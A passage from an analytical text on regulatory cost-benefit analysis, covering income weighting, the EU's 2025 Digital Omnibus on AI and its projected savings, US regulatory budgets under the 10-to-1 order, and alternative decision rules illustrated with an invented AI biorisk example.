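The exponent ε determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed such weights and suggested an ε of 1.4. Suppose a test costs people with twice the median income $10 million, and spares people with half the median income $8 million of damage from power cuts:

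| | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to richer people | $10 million | 0.38 | $3.8 million |
| Benefit to poorer people | $8 million | 2.64 | $21.1 million |

The test passes easily with weights but fails without them. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, have argued that governments should help poorer people through taxes and benefits rather than legal rules, because using legal rules wastes more. Their argument is strong when the government actually makes the payments, but a regulator can't require Congress to make them.

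American agencies use the same value of life for rich and poor, although poorer people would pay less for the same fall in risk, so applying income weights to that value would adjust for income twice. The weights also do not address consent, since a rich person who dies in an epidemic did not agree to the risk either. Under the 2003 circular, now back in force, agencies should describe who gains and who loses separately from the total, which at least keeps the moral judgement visible.

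### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the EU's AI Act. The bill is a good test of the criticism that officials count only one side. The Commission projected savings of 297.2 to 433.2 million euros but prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing.

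Niestadt lists the main savings, and the adopted regulation contains a weaker version of some of the changes behind them:

| Proposed change | Projected saving | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | Companies must still take measures to support staff's understanding |
| High-risk rules wait until technical standards are ready | €68–204 million | High-risk rules start later, on fixed dates |
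| Simpler documents for small mid-caps, companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms | €2.5 million | Small mid-caps get some of the relief meant for smaller firms |
| Developers no longer register systems that they judge exempt from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million | Developers must still register them, but with less information |

The four items add up to between 293.4 and 429.4 million euros, so smaller savings presumably make up the rest.

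The European Commission based the second saving on its 2021 estimate that the high-risk rules would cost developers 100 to 500 million euros a year, plus 100 million for verification. It calculated the saving as 34 per cent of the low and high totals, because 34 per cent was the average rise in cost it derived from a survey about missing standards. Only 44 companies responded to the survey, and the published percentages are consistent with either 15 or 30 answers to the question about cost. Companies that gave an estimate reported an average rise of about 57 per cent, which would increase the saving to between 113 and 340 million euros.

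The figure for small mid-caps contains a mistake. Officials assumed that 41 per cent of the EU's 38,000 small mid-caps use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of those developers have high-risk systems. This gives about 520 companies, but the officials used 1,250, which more than doubled the estimated saving.

A larger problem is that officials estimated savings without estimating what the public would lose. The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) gives registration as an example. The proposal would have saved companies 100 euros each, or 148,500 euros in total. But authorities would have found it harder to see which developers had exempted themselves, and checking up on them might have cost more than the companies saved. Under the Commission's own toolbox, analysts should consider indirect costs and lost benefits alongside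 any saving. The proposal did include one public cost, 53 full-time staff for new tasks at the EU's AI Office, 15 of whom would come from other posts.

Using this method, the Commission counted about a quarter of what companies would save from the delay and none of the protection the public would lose. If the high-risk rules start a year late, companies avoid the whole cost of complying that year as well as the extra 34 per cent. Together, these savings come to between 268 and 804 million euros on the Commission's figures, though some companies will already have spent part of that on preparing. In the same year, the public goes without the protection of the rules, such as checks on software that sorts job applicants.

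There were also options to compare, such as fixed starting dates and dates tied to the standards. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, asked for fixed dates. Legislators chose them, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have started. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

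Legislators also kept a duty on companies to help their staff understand AI. The Commission had expected between half and three-quarters of its projected savings to come from removing that duty, so its total no longer applies to the law.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration in similar shortcuts the Commission took when preparing proposals on company sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had called these proposals urgent and skipped impact assessments. In one case it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. It has since promised to record and publish its reasons for such exceptions. The decision did not cover the AI proposal, which the Commission had defended as technical rather than urgent.

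Critics of cost-benefit analysis can fairly cite the omnibus as a case in which officials counted what was easy to count. But the fault was that the analysis was incomplete, since a full one would have had to include the harm to job applicants and others during the delay.

### Regulatory budgets

The omnibus was also part of a wider campaign to cut costs, which aims to reduce administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2029, and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized firms, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The United States goes further with a regulatory budget, which caps the total cost of the rules an agency may impose, whatever their benefits.

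President Trump created this budget in the same executive order that restored the 2003 circular. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that an agency issuing a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules or guidance documents to repeal. For fiscal 2025, the cost of all new rules minus the savings from repeals also had to be "significantly less than zero". In later years, the budget office sets each agency's allowance, according to Columbia Law School's *Trump Administration Institutes "10-to-1" Deregulation Rule*.

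Suppose an agency with an allowance of zero wants to require AI evaluations that cost $15 million a year and prevent $25 million of harm. It can make room by repealing either of two old rules, each of which costs companies $20 million a year. One prevents $4 million of harm and the other prevents $60 million:

| What the agency does | Change in cost | Change in harm prevented | Net gain to society |
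|---|---|---|---|
| Requires evaluations, repeals the wasteful rule | −$5 million | +$21 million | $26 million |
| Requires evaluations, repeals the valuable rule | −$5 million | −$35 million | −$30 million |
| Keeps both old rules and drops the evaluations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three choices stay within the cap, and the first two are equally good under the budget. The order's separate requirement of ten repeals would also apply. An agency that still does a proper cost-benefit analysis of each repeal would notice the difference, but the cap gives it no reason to prefer repealing the wasteful rule.

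Defenders of a cap argue, with good reason, that agencies need one even though they already analyse each new rule, because they have little reason to remove old rules and the money companies spend on compliance never appears in the government's accounts. A cap makes officials look for waste, much as a spending limit does. The White House also stresses in the order that the accumulation of rules restrains economic growth and the country's ability to innovate. A cap can therefore do some good when agencies have plenty of wasteful rules to repeal, but it does more harm as those rules run out.

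The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* counts 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulatory ones in the first year, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and counting only those makes the ratio 43 to 1. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump 2.0*, from a think tank that favours regulatory budgets, cites an official figure of $212 billion in savings and describes an effective freeze on most major new rules. The accounts record only costs and savings, so the $212 billion does not subtract the value of any protection the public lost.

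### Could cost-benefit review block a federal AI rule?

Even without a cap, a federal rule on the most capable AI models must pass cost-benefit review. A 2024 inquiry examined whether this review could stop such a rule, for example because officials counted slower innovation as a large cost. It traced a rule's path from the agency that writes it, through OIRA, to the courts, and found that the review was usually a weak obstacle.

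Economic analysis seldom determines what an agency does, and staff often write it after they have settled on the rule. OIRA then works with the agency to improve the draft. Agencies withdraw about 6 per cent of rules at this stage, and OIRA formally sends back fewer than 1 per cent. OIRA rarely weakens a strict rule that the administration wants.

Many analyses are also too superficial to support a specific change, so a good analysis can make a rule easier to cut. If an agency calculated the cost and benefit of each extra week of testing, OIRA could ask it to drop the last week, but a vague duty to manage serious risks would give OIRA little to cut. The inquiry guessed that fewer than 15 per cent of rules come with an analysis good enough to expose them in this way, though the share might be higher for AI rules.

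Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and about 30 per cent of the challenged rules fail. But judges usually look for legal and procedural faults. When they examine the economics, they mostly check that the agency gave a reason for each choice, such as its discount rate, and accept the choice if reasonable people could disagree about it.

The inquiry's author called this understanding "rickety". Most of its judgements came from reading or talking to two to four people, and some from only one. The author could not tell whether an agency would weaken its own AI rule before anyone else saw it. The author also warned that some judges appointed in Trump's first term might examine the economics much more aggressively.

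The obstacles have grown since then. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The doctrine did not cover economic analysis, but judges who defer less to agencies on legal interpretation may also defer less on economics. The return of the 2003 circular has lowered the calculated value of distant benefits. The inquiry also warned that a second Trump administration might bring back cost caps, which could become a strong constraint.

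With the cap in force, an AI rule can pass a cost-benefit test and still fail because the agency cannot find enough existing regulation to repeal. The order exempts rules on national security functions, so an agency might argue that tests for biological weapons fall outside the cap. Political will probably matters more than either the cap or the analysis, because OIRA is unlikely to block an AI rule that the president wants, and a rule the president opposes is unlikely to take effect even with a strong analysis.

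### Other ways to decide

Officials who reject cost-benefit analysis still have to choose how strict a rule should be. Suppose five developers have models that might help someone start an epidemic, which would do $10 billion of harm. Without a rule, the chance of this is 0.5 per cent a year. Officials are considering four requirements, with invented figures:

| Requirement | Yearly cost | Remaining chance | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
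|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | $5 million | 0.40% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Full tests | $15 million | 0.25% | $25 million | $10 million |
| Full tests, repeated by outsiders | $40 million | 0.20% | $30 million | −$10 million |
| No release until the developer proves the model safe | $500 million | 0.05% | $45 million | −$455 million |

Cost-benefit analysis favours full tests, which have the highest net benefit. Other decision rules need different information and can lead to a different choice:

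| Decision rule | Choice | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness, with a target of 0.20% | Outside repeats | Costs, fall in risk |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Full tests or outside repeats | Costs, fall in risk, value of harm, how far to favour safety |
| Feasibility | Outside repeats | What developers can do and afford |
| Strong precaution | No release without proof | What counts as proof |
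| 0.5% of research spending | Full tests | Research budgets, what counts as safety work |

In a **cost-effectiveness analysis**, officials set a safety target and look for the cheapest way to reach it. They don't have to price a life, but somebody has to choose the target. Full tests meet a target of 0.25 per cent and cost $15 million. Lowering the target to 0.20 per cent adds $25 million, and to decide whether that is worth it, officials still have to compare money with lives. They also need to measure the risk. If they use a substitute, such as the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks, developers may meet the target without making an epidemic much less likely.

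**As low as reasonably practicable.** British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the example, outside repeats add $25 million to the cost of full tests and prevent another $5 million of harm, so the extra cost is five times the extra benefit. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the British safety regulator suggested accepting costs of up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high ones. Under those limits, officials should require outside repeats as well as full tests if they class the risk as high, but only full tests if they class it as low.

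This rule openly favours safety, which suits a danger that most victims never agreed to. But it needs the same uncertain estimates as cost-benefit analysis. British inspectors often avoid the calculation by asking whether a company follows established good practice, but little such practice exists yet for the largest AI models.

**Feasibility.** American law requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances as far as is feasible. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that this rules out a cost-benefit test, because Congress had already put workers' health first. OSHA must show that a risk is significant and then determine what technology can achieve and what the industry can afford. If AI developers could each pay $8 million a year but not $100 million, officials would require outside repeats. They would need the developers' accounts but only a rough idea of the chance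 of an epidemic. But what a company can afford has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A rich developer might have to pay for a nearly useless test, and a poor one could skip an important test even if its model were more dangerous.

**Precaution.** Under the mild version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few economists would object, but officials can't use this principle to choose among the four requirements. A stronger version requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Since tests can miss a dangerous ability, no developer could prove this completely, so the rule could become a ban.

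Sunstein objects that strong precaution can forbid every option, because withholding a model also has risks. A patient may wait longer for a drug, or a less careful company may take the lead. Precaution makes the most sense when the worst outcome is irreversible and officials expect to learn much more by waiting.

Regulators could require each developer to spend **a fixed share of its research budget** on safety. Officials wouldn't need to estimate any risk, and the amount would grow with the budget. If five developers each spend $800 million a year on research, a share of 0.5 per cent gives $4 million each, or $20 million in total. That pays for full tests and leaves $5 million, which developers would have to spend on safety whether or not they had a good use for it. Developers could also relabel product work as safety work, and a start-up with a research budget of $10 million would owe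 only $50,000. If its model were designed for biology, it could comply without paying for even the basic tests.
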